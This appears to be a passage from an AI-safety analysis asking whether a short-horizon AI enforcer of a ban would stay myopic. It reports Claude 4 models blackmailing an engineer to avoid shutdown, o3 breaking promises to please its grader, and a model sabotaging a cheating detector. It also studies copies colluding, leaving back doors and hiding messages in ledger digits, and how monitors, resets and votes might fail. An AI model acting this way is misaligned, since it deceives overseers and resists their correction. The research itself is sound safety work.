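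Agents in large populations also often cooperated under population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of agents from the best 20%. Each agent still learned with REINFORCE and a γ of 0, and the rewards were the same as before. More frequent replacement increased cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues think cooperation arises in two ways. Selecting agents after several rounds favours those that set themselves up well for the later ones. But cooperation also appeared when agents were selected after every round, which a longer time scale can't explain. In that case, an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last round as well, so it is already benefiting from that earlier cooperation when its performance is measured.

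They also tried a remedy they call context swapping. Each agent moves to a different copy of the game every round, so the benefit of its cooperation goes to whichever agent arrives next. This reduced cooperation to near the level without selection, although it still reached 20% in a population of ten with selection every round.

Context swapping worked poorly in a simulated news service, where each recommendation could change what readers liked and whether they came back. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made readers' interests shift faster and further. An enforcer would similarly change the governments and laboratories it deals with next.

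### What this implies for language models

Many developers train language models with algorithms related to REINFORCE. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes one in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others.

This kind of comparison should keep training myopic. Suppose that in Krueger's game, half of the responses to a prompt defect and half cooperate. If the previous episode left a good state, the defectors get 1/2 and the cooperators get 0. If it left a bad state, the defectors get −1/2 and the cooperators get −1. The defectors score half a point more either way, so the update favours defecting.

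That argument rests only on the algorithm, though, and there seems to be no published repeat of the experiment on a large language model. Krueger's agent was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. A language model is trained on a large part of what people have written before anyone rewards it, and it may be able to work out how its training works. Recent experiments on language models have mostly tested whether they pursue reward and whether their good behaviour carries over to new situations, which are related but different questions.

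### Where unrewarded long-term goals could come from

Carlsmith's basic reason to expect beyond-episode goals is that goals don't come with time limits by default. An AI with five minutes to solve a maths problem might learn to want the problem solved, and it could still want that in the sixth minute. Making it indifferent to what happens after the five minutes would take extra work, which developers may not know how to do.

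An AI may also measure time in units other than hours and days, such as steps in a simulation or words exchanged with a user. An AI that learns to finish each job within 100 clicks has learned a kind of limit, but 100 clicks might take an afternoon in one office and a year in another where it has to wait for replies.

However, a goal can be short-term without mentioning time. An AI might care that its answer is honest but not care what the answer leads to. An enforcer that wanted only for each inspection report to be accurate would have no goal beyond the episode. A network might learn that kind of goal more naturally than a desire for points that ends on the last day of the month.

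An AI could also pick up long-term goals from human writing, which is full of people who care about their grandchildren or their country's future, and of fictional machines with grand plans. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found signs that such stories affect behaviour when they investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the models fell back on what they had read about how AIs behave, most likely in science fiction. This shows that the models can bring motives to an episode that nobody rewarded there, but it doesn't show that they had long-term goals.

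Developers might also instil long-term goals deliberately. A company that wants higher profits over the coming year can't wait a year to score each episode, so it might reward each short piece of work by how much it seems likely to raise those profits. The AI in the billion-dollar example was rewarded this way and cared only about the reward. But Carlsmith points out that such an AI may learn to care about the profits instead. Short episodes would then have produced a beyond-episode goal, as the company intended.

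An enforcer's overseers would be in the same position if they trained it with a closing condition, a value estimate or MONA's approval. This training might teach it to care about the ban's survival, but it would get the same scores whether or not it did. The overseers' judgements would also be too imprecise to determine which long-term goal it learned. An enforcer that wanted the ban to last and one that wanted to remain in charge of it could behave alike for years.

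Training an AI on longer tasks probably makes it somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode. No training update can depend on what happens in a trillion years, so training on month-long tasks doesn't directly push an AI to care about what happens then. But it gives the AI much more practice at thinking about distant consequences than training on five-minute tasks does. Carlsmith suspects that this makes beyond-episode goals more likely, but admits that part of this intuition is hard to justify.

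Training might even turn a short-term goal into a long-term one. An AI with a long-term goal could have a reason to score well now, so that developers don't change it, and training might therefore favour such a goal. Carlsmith doubts that this would happen easily, because training works through tiny adjustments that each have to improve the score. It is hard to imagine a tiny change to a man's brain that would turn his wish to spend time with his family into a concern for the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule it out, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve in a very large network aren't reliable.

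Finally, developers train several versions of a model, discard those that misbehave in tests and build on the rest, which resembles population-based training. Carlsmith thinks this sort of selection is generally much weaker than the updates themselves. But it could favour long-term goals, because a model that wants to be deployed has a reason to hide its faults from testers, while a model that cares only about the current test doesn't mind being rejected afterwards.

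Developers can try to train long-term goals away. They could offer the coin collector more coins later if it gives up coins now, and penalise it for accepting. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that this would work while the AI doesn't understand that it is in training. Once it does, it might refuse the trade to protect its goal, so the developers would learn little from the refusal.

### Reward in this episode, or in all of them?

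Even an AI that wants reward for its own sake might not have a short-term goal. In the 2026 debate about such AIs, Anders Woodruff and Alex Mallen point out that one could want reward only for its current episode, or for every copy of itself in every episode. They give tentative probabilities for models deployed in the near future, assuming the model is a reward-seeker of one of these kinds.

The differences show up in a task that developers call a confession. After one episode, the model has to report in a separate episode whether it cheated in the first, and it earns reward for honesty.

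| What the model seeks | Probability | Likely response after cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the current episode | 55% | Confesses, because honesty pays now |
| Reward beyond it, without hiding this | 20% | Keeps quiet, so that the cheat will work again |
| Reward beyond it, while protecting this goal from training | 25% | Confesses, to avoid being changed |

Keeping quiet lowers the score for the confession, so training should tend to remove the behaviour in the second row. Training might do this by making the model care only about the current episode, or by teaching it to hide its wider interest. Woodruff and Mallen think the first is somewhat more likely, because the two motives are so similar that a small change in what the model regards as itself could turn one into the other. They also doubt that near-future models will be good at protecting their goals, and expect developers to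 use more training in which episodes affect one another. They note that Claude 4.6 Opus sometimes expresses concern about a conversation ending, as if it identified partly with that conversation instead of with Claude in general.

Other considerations suggest that training could make a model care about reward beyond its own episode. Written texts tend to refer to an AI model by a single name, and developers often train one consistent character into all its copies, so a model may start out thinking of the copies as itself. Most current training also keeps episodes separate, so a model rarely has an opportunity to lose reward by helping another copy. As weak evidence, one model that researchers had trained to cheat wrote a deliberately faulty prompt for a cheating detector, even though nobody would use the detector on it during that episode.

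The percentages are judgements, and Woodruff and Mallen list evidence that would improve them. Nobody knows how prominent each motive is after a model has read its training texts and acquired its character. It is also unclear whether a model usually changes its goal or just its strategy when the goal leads to low scores, and how easily goals could spread between running copies after deployment. On current estimates, an enforcer known to seek reward is only slightly more likely than not to have the short horizon its designers wanted.

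### Measuring how far models follow their graders

There is better evidence on whether training makes models seek reward at all. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tests how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work.

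They couldn't simply tell a model what the grader liked, because it might recognise a test and behave accordingly. They changed its beliefs through further training instead:

1. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented a false claim as fact. One set might describe a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, while another described OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty.
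2. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour.

The conflict between the two authorities matters because in early trials with only one, models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing as that authority, so the researchers couldn't tell whom a model was trying to please.

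In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
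|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models also sided increasingly with the grader on harmless matters of programming style, while their response to other authorities changed much less. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a similar pattern in a test about falsifying records.

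A check of the method used models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 points after that training. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had not learned to cheat as thoroughly shifted much less. These results suggest that the method measures something real, though training on so many documents could also change a model in other ways.

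None of this measures a time horizon, however. A model might follow the grader because it wants today's reward, or because it wants to get through training unchanged and pursue something else in ten years. Højmark and colleagues say their definition doesn't separate the two. Some of the team have since proposed varying what a model believes about whether graders can interfere with its long-term goals. A test of horizon could similarly teach one copy of a model that notes left in a shared folder will help later copies score well, and teach another copy that somebody deletes the notes every night. If only the first copy gave up points to write notes, it would presumably care about more than its own episode.

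The study gives some support to the idea that training can produce an AI that responds closely to its score. Most of the scoring rules for a short-horizon enforcer rely on this. The study also shows that the resulting good behaviour could be fragile, since the late version of o3 usually kept its promise when it believed honesty would be rewarded and usually broke it when it believed the opposite. Overseers of a similar enforcer would have to control both the scoring rule and what the enforcer believed about it.

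### Would a short horizon survive a change of job?

Suppose developers managed to train an AI that cared only about its current task, and confirmed this in tests. The training would probably consist of simulations and ordinary office work, because the AI couldn't practise on a real world order before taking charge of one.

Anthropic has seen safety training fail to carry over to a much smaller change of role. The Claude 4 models' safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations. According to Kutasov and colleagues, that had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but not for models that acted on their own with software tools. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

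The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the test. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Using examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values brought the rate down to about 3%, and a larger set of these brought it down to about 1%. But training on cases so close to the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits.

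Training on quite different material worked better. A set of examples in which the AI gives careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma produced the same improvement as the largest set of temptations, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

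If a short horizon works the same way, training an AI on cases where it has to ignore next month may mostly teach it to pass those cases. Explaining the reasons might work better, but those reasons are long-term. People want an enforcer to have a short horizon so that it doesn't accumulate power and their descendants keep control of the world. An AI that accepted those reasons might come to care about those outcomes, which would give it a long-term goal. This could still be a good outcome, but it wouldn't be the design its developers intended.

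Later reports are mixed. Lindsey (2026) writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI had more success using reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility in realistic scenarios, which improved results on several other alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced OpenAI's main results on one small open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. None of this work involved training a model to have a short horizon, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a short horizon would last.

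Developers also increasingly use AI to write the training material. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 for documents that would teach a model to accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested exception that let a model decline to carry out a change it found abhorrent. The finished model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents it had trained on, though the same technique instilled other beliefs. This is one user's anecdote, and Claude may just have repeated a common idea. But developers who want an enforcer to be indifferent to its own future should at least read the training documents another AI writes for that purpose.

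### Training an enforcer while it is in service

An enforcer would probably need further training on the job, because its opponents would keep changing their methods. Each month's record would then become training data, and each month would start from the conditions the previous month left. This setup is much closer to Krueger's game than to the way language models are usually trained.

Suppose twenty copies of the enforcer each supervise one region. As in the game, preparing for next month lowers a copy's score by half a point this month and raises its next score by one point. If developers updated each copy every month with a method like REINFORCE, the copies should learn not to prepare. But if they also replaced the four worst copies every year with copies of the four best, the replacement would favour preparation, because a copy that prepared every month would finish the year 5 points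 ahead of one that never did.

Some of that preparation, such as repairing sensors, would be welcome. But a copy could also improve next month's score by leaving a few small illegal clusters alone until they were easy to catch, or by frightening inspectors who might have given it a low score. The developers couldn't tell these tactics from repairs by looking at the yearly totals. They might think they were training twenty short-sighted enforcers while the yearly replacement rewarded planning ahead.

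Monthly updates would have the opposite effect, since a copy that gave up points would score worse that month. In ordinary training, this direct pressure is probably far stronger than selection between models. But an enforcer in service might get only twelve scores a year, so one round of selection would be relatively important.

Developers also couldn't run the same month several times and compare the results, as they do with responses to a prompt, so they would have to compare months and regions that began in different conditions. REINFORCE should still be myopic on average, but it would learn slowly from so few noisy scores. Developers might then prefer an algorithm that makes better use of old data, such as Q-learning, but that is the algorithm that sometimes learned to cooperate.

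The records would also be skewed. If a copy stopped inspecting a difficult site, it would record no violations there, and the neglect could look harmless at the next update. This could affect how later versions behaved even if the enforcer had no long-term goal and no goal concerning its own training.

Context swapping would mean moving the copies between regions every month, so that none of them benefited from its own preparations. Each move would lose local knowledge. The method also works only if the regions don't affect one another, but smuggled chips and diplomatic quarrels cross borders. If all twenty copies ran on one shared network, moving them would achieve very little.

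A stricter solution is to stop training the enforcer on its own record. Developers could leave it unchanged while it served and train its replacement on simulated months that all started from the same conditions. Bad months in the real world would then not directly affect the updates. But people would still choose between replacements partly by how well earlier versions had done. An enforcer that couldn't learn on the job would also fall behind violators who could.

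## Whether a series of short-term agents acts as one long-term planner

If people replace the enforcer every month with a fresh copy that cares only about its own month, the copies could together still behave like one long-term planner. This is partly intended. If each copy has to leave the world in the safe set, the series can keep a ban in place for a century, but whoever worked out the safe set did the long-term planning.

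The series might also pursue a long-term aim that nobody gave it. This would require some link between one month and the next, but the link doesn't have to be a message.

### Copies that expect each other to choose alike

*Open Problems in Myopia*, by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, describes a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 points in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it. Xu and Hubinger want agents to press it reliably, because an agent that doesn't is giving up reward now to get more later, and an agent that deceives its trainers does the same.

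But suppose the agent knows that the same program ran in the previous episode. It might reason that its predecessor probably made the same choice it is about to make. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so the agent gets 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it holds back, its predecessor probably did too, so the agent gets 0. Holding back looks better by 9 points, even though the agent doesn't care about the next episode. This reasoning is called superrationality.

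The idea is easiest to accept for perfect copies. In *Can you control the past*, Carlsmith describes a deterministic AI that wants money only for itself and plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy far away. Both run the same program on the same inputs, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. With Xu and Hubinger's numbers, a much weaker resemblance would be enough, because holding back has the higher expected score whenever the agent thinks there is more than a 55% chance that its predecessor made the same choice.

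This reasoning fails under causal decision theory, which many philosophers support. Under that theory, only an action's effects count, and pressing a button now can't change what happened last month. Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* distinguishes two ways a strategy can affect an agent's payoff, through the direct effects of its actions and through other players' knowledge of the strategy. A causal reasoner considers only the direct effects. Nobody knows which kind of reasoning a trained AI would use when it mattered.

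For an enforcer, holding back might mean giving up a point to leave its successor a back door into the scoring system. If every copy reasoned this way, the series would maintain a back door for years without any copy caring about the future or sending a message. Ordinary training should discourage this, but it can't correct a copy that starts reasoning this way only after deployment.

The argument is weaker if the agent can see what its predecessor did. If an enforcer checks the scoring system on its first morning and finds no back door, its own choice is no longer evidence about its predecessor's, so it should keep its point rather than leave a back door. An agent would still leave one only if it followed the policy it would have preferred before looking, as some decision theories recommend. Overseers should therefore tell each copy, early and truthfully, what the last one left behind.

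Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. Xu and Hubinger change the button so that pressing it takes 10 points from every agent after the thousandth episode. An agent that sees more than a 10% chance of being one of them won't press it, purely to protect its own score. An enforcer with no memory might not know whether it is in its third month or its three-thousandth. Overseers could tell it the date, but an AI trained on thousands of simulated months has some reason to doubt the date it is given.

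Selfish agents could also cooperate if their rewards might get mixed up. In another of Xu and Hubinger's examples, two agents would normally betray each other, but there is a 50% chance that their actions get swapped before rewards are calculated. Each does best by cooperating, because betrayal is as likely to hurt the betrayer as the other agent. The same incentive would arise if overseers couldn't tell which of two enforcers had done which work.

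### Forecasts that make themselves true

Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine that answers questions about the future. An intern at the company points out that people will act on its answers, so several predictions might each come true if the machine announced them, and it would somehow have to choose between them. Other employees offer competing theories of what it will do, and none is entirely right.

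Suppose an enforcer publishes the chance that a certain government will leave the treaty this year. If the figure is above 50%, the government's allies start making other arrangements, and the real chance becomes 95%. If it is below 50%, they stay calm and the real chance is 20%. Either 95% or 20% would then be an accurate forecast, but near-certain events are easier to predict. If the overseers penalise the squared error, the average penalty is about 0.05 for announcing 95% and 0.16 for announcing 20%. An enforcer that understood its influence and wanted only to minimise this penalty would therefore announce 95%.

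An enforcer that didn't understand its influence could produce the same result. Suppose it makes such forecasts about many similar governments, and after each round the developers move its forecasts closer to what happened. Forecasts that start at 60% will climb to 95%, while those that start at 40% will fall to 20%. The treaty could collapse this way even though neither the developers nor any copy of the enforcer was aiming for it.

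This matters for any scoring rule that uses forecasts. Overseers could reduce the problem by sealing some forecasts until the outcome is known and scoring only those, since a forecast that nobody reads can't influence anyone. Governments would then get less warning, and the sealed forecasts might be the ones they most needed.

### An agent that ignores its own successors

Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory", under which an agent would never cooperate with its copies in this way. Adam Shimi and Hubinger proposed a candidate in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). LCDT stands for Lonely CDT, where CDT is causal decision theory. An LCDT agent decides as follows:

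1. It draws up a causal model, with arrows running from causes to effects, that includes its own decision and everyone else's.
2. It cuts the last arrow on every path from its own decision to any other agent's decision. Its own later decisions count as another agent's.
3. It fills each gap with a fixed guess about what it will do, so that the other decisions no longer depend on what it actually does.
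4. It chooses the action with the best results in the altered model.

The agent can still use the real arrows when it learns about the world, and ignores them only when it makes a decision. It therefore treats its overseers' decisions as already settled, so it has no reason to behave well now to earn their trust later. If it has bad intentions, they should be visible in training.

LCDT would severely limit an enforcer. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that an LCDT agent couldn't even ask a person to open a door, because it would expect the request to have no effect. For the same reason, an LCDT enforcer would see no point in warning a government or imposing sanctions to deter others. It would still expect to stop a training run by cutting off the electricity, since a power line isn't an agent. It would therefore be bad at diplomacy and strongly prefer physical force, which is close to the opposite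 of what Neyman wants from a night watchman.

In the comments on the post, Joe Collman raised the related objection that the agent would accept any amount of harm to people's choices for a tiny gain elsewhere. It might also delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes that its future self will act the same either way. Hubinger replied that LCDT is supposed to prevent deception, and that developers would see such behaviour in training and correct it. This is a reasonable reply for an AI whose training resembles its job. An enforcer's training wouldn't resemble its job, so its developers might first see some of the harm after arming it.

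Collman also doubted that the altered model makes sense. An LCDT agent deciding whether to burn someone's kite has to assume that doing so won't change the person's options, so its model may contain both a pile of ashes and a person still flying the kite. Hubinger accepted this oddity because it arises only when the agent makes decisions and doesn't affect what it learns. Even so, an enforcer might badly misjudge the effects of a raid if it assumed that the officials it arrested would still be at work afterward.

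LCDT doesn't rule out every long plan either. An agent might start building a paperclip factory if it expects its later self to continue and no other agent has to make a decision for the factory to produce paperclips. LCDT also relies on the agent recognising which things are agents. If its model represents a ministry as a machine that turns documents into permits, LCDT doesn't stop it from manipulating the ministry.

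Shimi and Hubinger think LCDT would be most useful for simulating a trustworthy decision-maker, such as a person who can consult many simulated copies of themselves. The agent would only have to work out what the simulated person would do and then do the same. Collman responded that most problems, including deception, "get moved to the simulation rather than solved". If the simulated person plans for the next century, the enforcer in effect does too.

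### How one copy's goal could spread

Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) that even if the copies started out with no interest in each other, one of them might acquire a long-term goal and pass it on. The goal might arise by chance, or because someone gave one copy an unusually ambitious task. It could also grow out of a copy's attempt to hide a small offence, if the copy then had to hide the cover-up too. Or a copy that wants reward might notice that nobody is training it any more, wonder what it should want instead, and reach an unpredictable answer.

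Unlike a copy that aims for a high score this month, a copy with a plan for the next fifty years has a reason to recruit its successors. It could leave them instructions in memory files, chat channels or shared code. Even if long-term goals are very rare at first, they therefore have an advantage over short-term ones.

Suppose 10,000 copies work each month and each has a one-in-a-million chance of acquiring such a goal. The chance that at least one does is about 11% in a year and 70% in ten years. Suppose also that 20 later copies read each affected copy's notes and a tenth of them adopt the goal. Each affected copy then produces two more, and there will be about a thousand in the tenth generation. If auditors remove 60% of the notes before anyone reads them, each affected copy produces 0.8 more on average, and the goal dies out. This happens whenever the average stays below one, so the auditors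 can miss some notes and still stop the spread.

Mallen thinks this is the most plausible way for an AI company to catastrophically lose control of the AI it uses internally, though at present only "among implausible options". Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* also rates it as quite unlikely for current AIs, which are too unreliable. Another reason for doubt, raised in the discussion around *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, is that selection among written memories is probably weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning.

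Separate runs of AI agents can clearly communicate with each other. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* describes a recent incident in which agents shared hacking techniques between independent runs through code repositories and public message boards. Sharing techniques isn't the same as passing on a goal, but copies of an AI enforcing a world order would have many more opportunities to communicate than those agents did, because they would share an employer, a set of files and a job with no end date.

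### Keeping records without passing on plans

The simplest defence would be to pass nothing from one copy to the next, but then nobody could catch a plant manager who steals a little uranium every month.

The overseers could instead keep a shared memory and restrict what it contains. A ledger with fixed columns for the site, the date and the measured amount would let them detect a slow theft while leaving little room for other messages. Even so, a copy that makes 1,000 entries a month and can choose one meaningless final digit in each can hide a message of about 400 characters. Rounding every figure to the accuracy of the instrument would remove that digit. Mallen also suggests paraphrasing what monitoring systems read, which would disrupt messages that depend on exact wording.

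Findings from investigations are harder to record in columns, because inspectors need to know things like why a colleague distrusted a certain manager, or which explanation for a missing shipment seemed rehearsed. A free-text field could hold these suspicions, but it could also hold advice such as "don't report this site yet". People could read the entries before passing them on, but they would have to judge whether that advice was part of a conspiracy or a sensible way to avoid alerting a smuggler.

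Even if the overseers erase every note a copy leaves, the copy can still influence its successors through the changes it makes to the world. For example, a copy that places sensors around one ministry and leaves another unwatched affects what its successors will discover. The overseers can't reset the world each month, so the most they can do is inspect it at the handover.

### What resets, supervision and voting cost

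Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* contains the most detailed proposals for keeping a long-lived AI institution from drifting. Finnveden and colleagues wanted to protect whatever goal the institution started with, but the same measures could help keep the enforcers' objectives short-term.

Frequent resets suit jobs that don't need much background, but Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that an institution can't constantly reset every system and still act competently. An inspector who forgets everything at the end of each month might spend the first week of the next rereading files.

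For jobs that require long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the experienced one. In their example, an AI researcher spends a long time on a problem, and copies that have spent much less time on it must approve every insight or design. The supervisors couldn't judge the value of all the researcher's work, but they might be able to block anything catastrophic. They would also block good ideas that take months to appreciate, and an enforcer would need some of those ideas against inventive opponents.

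A majority vote among copies can correct drift that is effectively random. If each of 11 copies independently has a 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that most have drifted is about 0.03%. But if they all read the same persuasive argument, they may all drift in the same direction, and the vote won't correct it. The institution also has to run 11 copies to do one copy's work.

Finnveden and colleagues would have fresh copies of the original AI judge new or very important decisions. The institution would describe the situation differently to each copy, with the evidence in a different order, to see whether the verdict depended on the presentation. This takes time, and someone still has to write the descriptions.

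| Measure | Goals that spread through notes | Cooperation between similar copies | Cost in competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent resets | Removes them from the AI, but not from its files | Makes it more likely | Lost experience |
| Supervision by less exposed copies | Can block dangerous actions | Little help if the supervisors reason the same way | Delay, and rejection of hard ideas |
| Majority votes | Helps if few copies are affected | Little help if they all reason the same way | Several times the computing cost |
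| Fresh judges for big decisions | Helps if the descriptions are clean | Makes it more likely | Slow decisions |

As the third column shows, resetting every copy to the same state removes whatever it picked up while working, but also makes the copies as similar as possible. Each copy then has a better reason to expect the others to choose as it does. Using models from different developers would weaken that expectation, but the institution would have to test each model separately.

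Mallen proposes splitting large assignments into small ones for many AIs, so that no single AI has much to gain from an ambitious scheme. He compares the resulting loss of cooperation to the inefficiency that bureaucracy causes in human organisations. Finnveden and colleagues add that if AI systems can be harmed, constantly resetting and testing them might be seriously wrong.

### Who looks ahead when the rules go out of date

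If the enforcer doesn't plan for the long term, a human institution, a separate AI or the people who write the original rules must do so. The differences between them matter most when new technology makes the rules obsolete. For example, if the computing power needed to train a given model keeps falling by a factor of three each year, then after five years the draft treaty's limit on training would allow a model that originally needed 243 times that limit.

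Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how such limits should end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computing power used in training, and recommends the following:

- The cap applies for five years. At the start, the parties set up a new organisation to work out when AI development could safely resume.
- The organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the cap. They must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society.
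- The parties have to agree to the conditions. If they can't do so within five years, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it.
- A country can leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justify it.

This plan leaves the hardest question for later, when people should know more. Finke takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before they accepted binding limits. AI is developing too fast for that, so Finke would impose the limits immediately and postpone only the conditions for lifting them. The notice period is short because the quickest build of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A country outside the agreement could catch up in that time, and Finke wants the members to be able to respond.

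A human institution of this kind could also set the enforcer's closing conditions each term. It would have to tighten them as well as relax them because, as Finke points out, a cap on computing power alone doesn't stop AI from improving. If the institution met once a year, it would need to set the cap at no more than a third of the level it considered dangerous, to allow for a year's progress. A sudden breakthrough would still require an emergency meeting.

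Deadlock is the other danger. Under Finke's plan, the limits end if the parties can agree on neither the conditions nor an extension. Under Neyman's plan, the night watchman continues until the major powers agree to retire it. Anyone who prefers the default outcome has a reason to block agreement. Finke also expects companies to try to meet the conditions only nominally, and other groups to try to keep the limits after they are no longer needed, perhaps by deliberately causing AI accidents.

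A separate AI planner could respond much faster. It might notice a new training method within hours, work out which projects had become dangerous, and recommend a lower cap the same day. If it cared about the ban's distant future, it would also look for such changes unprompted. But people might not understand its reasons, and they would have little time to check them if the new method was already spreading.

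If rules are fixed at the start, nobody can weaken or repair them later. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by measurable features such as displacement and the width of gun barrels. Several members broke it in spirit or outright, and Japan gave notice that it would leave. Numerical rules can include a schedule, such as a cap that falls by a factor of three every year. That would work until progress sped up, and would be needlessly strict if progress slowed down.

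Fixed rules could instead describe the danger itself. Finke suggests restrictions on AI that can copy itself without help or do a large share of today's intellectual work. These wouldn't go out of date as quickly, but nobody yet has a test for such abilities that developers couldn't cheat. Finnveden and colleagues would store an AI judge along with the rules and start it afresh whenever a new case came up. A thousand years later, the judge would apply the same words to machines that nobody had imagined when the rules were written. If the judge couldn't do this reliably, the institution could stop all technological change so that no new cases arose, but that would sacrifice nearly everything else people might want from the future.

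| Who looks ahead | Response to a new training method | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human institution | New conditions at the next meeting, or an emergency one | Too slow, or deadlocked |
| Separate AI planner | New recommendation within hours or days | People approve what they don't understand |
| Numerical rules fixed at the start | None, except for scheduled changes | The ban continues but no longer prevents anything |
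| Fixed rules with an AI judge | The judge applies the old words to the new method | A bad interpretation that nobody can overrule |

A human institution advised by AI seems the best of these, because its members can change their minds and people can remove them. It would still need emergency rules for breakthroughs that happen between meetings.

### A planner without force and a force without plans

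If an AI planner supplies the foresight, the danger may seem only to move from the enforcer to the planner. The planner, rather than the enforcer, would care about the next century, and it would have the same reasons to want power. This resembles Collman's objection to LCDT.

The usual reply is that the planner and the enforcer are each less dangerous alone. A planner without weapons has to persuade someone to act, which gives people a chance to refuse. An enforcer without plans may misuse its power this month, but it has no reason to build up more for later. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the planner has a harmful aim. If it also controlled the weapons, the risk of harm would be about 5%. If people have to approve its plans and would catch four out of five harmful ones, the risk falls to 1%.

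That benefit depends entirely on the people between the planner and the enforcer. If they approve everything because the planner has been right for twenty years, the risk returns to 5%. If the planner sends its closing conditions directly to the enforcer's scoring system, nothing separates the two machines. The planner could add a requirement that the enforcer hold the cut-off keys to every data centre by the end of March, and the enforcer would collect the keys to pass its monthly check. Together they would have done what people feared from a single AI with long-term goals, without either breaking a rule.

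People could make their approval more meaningful by asking the planner for a proposed safe set, which is easier to check than to find. A checker only has to confirm that, from each state in the set, some action keeps the world in the set whatever the opponents do. A different AI, or an ordinary program, could test a large sample of states. This would make it harder for a planner that aimed to give the enforcer more power to include a false claim about a particular state.

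A planner could still mislead people when it lists the moves opponents can make. It could exaggerate a threat to make extra surveillance look necessary, or leave out a method it wanted someone to use. Planners from different developers could criticise one another's lists, though they might share the same blind spots.

The planner might not need a long-term goal either. Mallen suggests linking short-term forecasts. Suppose twelve AI forecasters work for one month each. From January to November, each earns points for predicting the figure that the next will announce. December's earns points for predicting whether the ban is still intact at the end of the year. If they all predict well, January's figure is a good estimate of the chance that the ban will last the year, although no forecaster looked more than a month ahead.

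If a ban has no end date, each forecast has to be about a specific day, such as the last day of 2040. Otherwise the forecasters would only have to match one another's forecasts, and they could announce 99% forever while the regime fell apart. Mallen also warns that such forecasts could make AIs more responsive to anyone outside the company who can offer distant rewards, and that cheating on a long-term measure could do more damage.

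An institution could use linked forecasts to estimate how likely each proposed rule was to keep the ban intact until 2040, but not to decide how much surveillance keeping the ban was worth, or whether people in 2040 should still want it.
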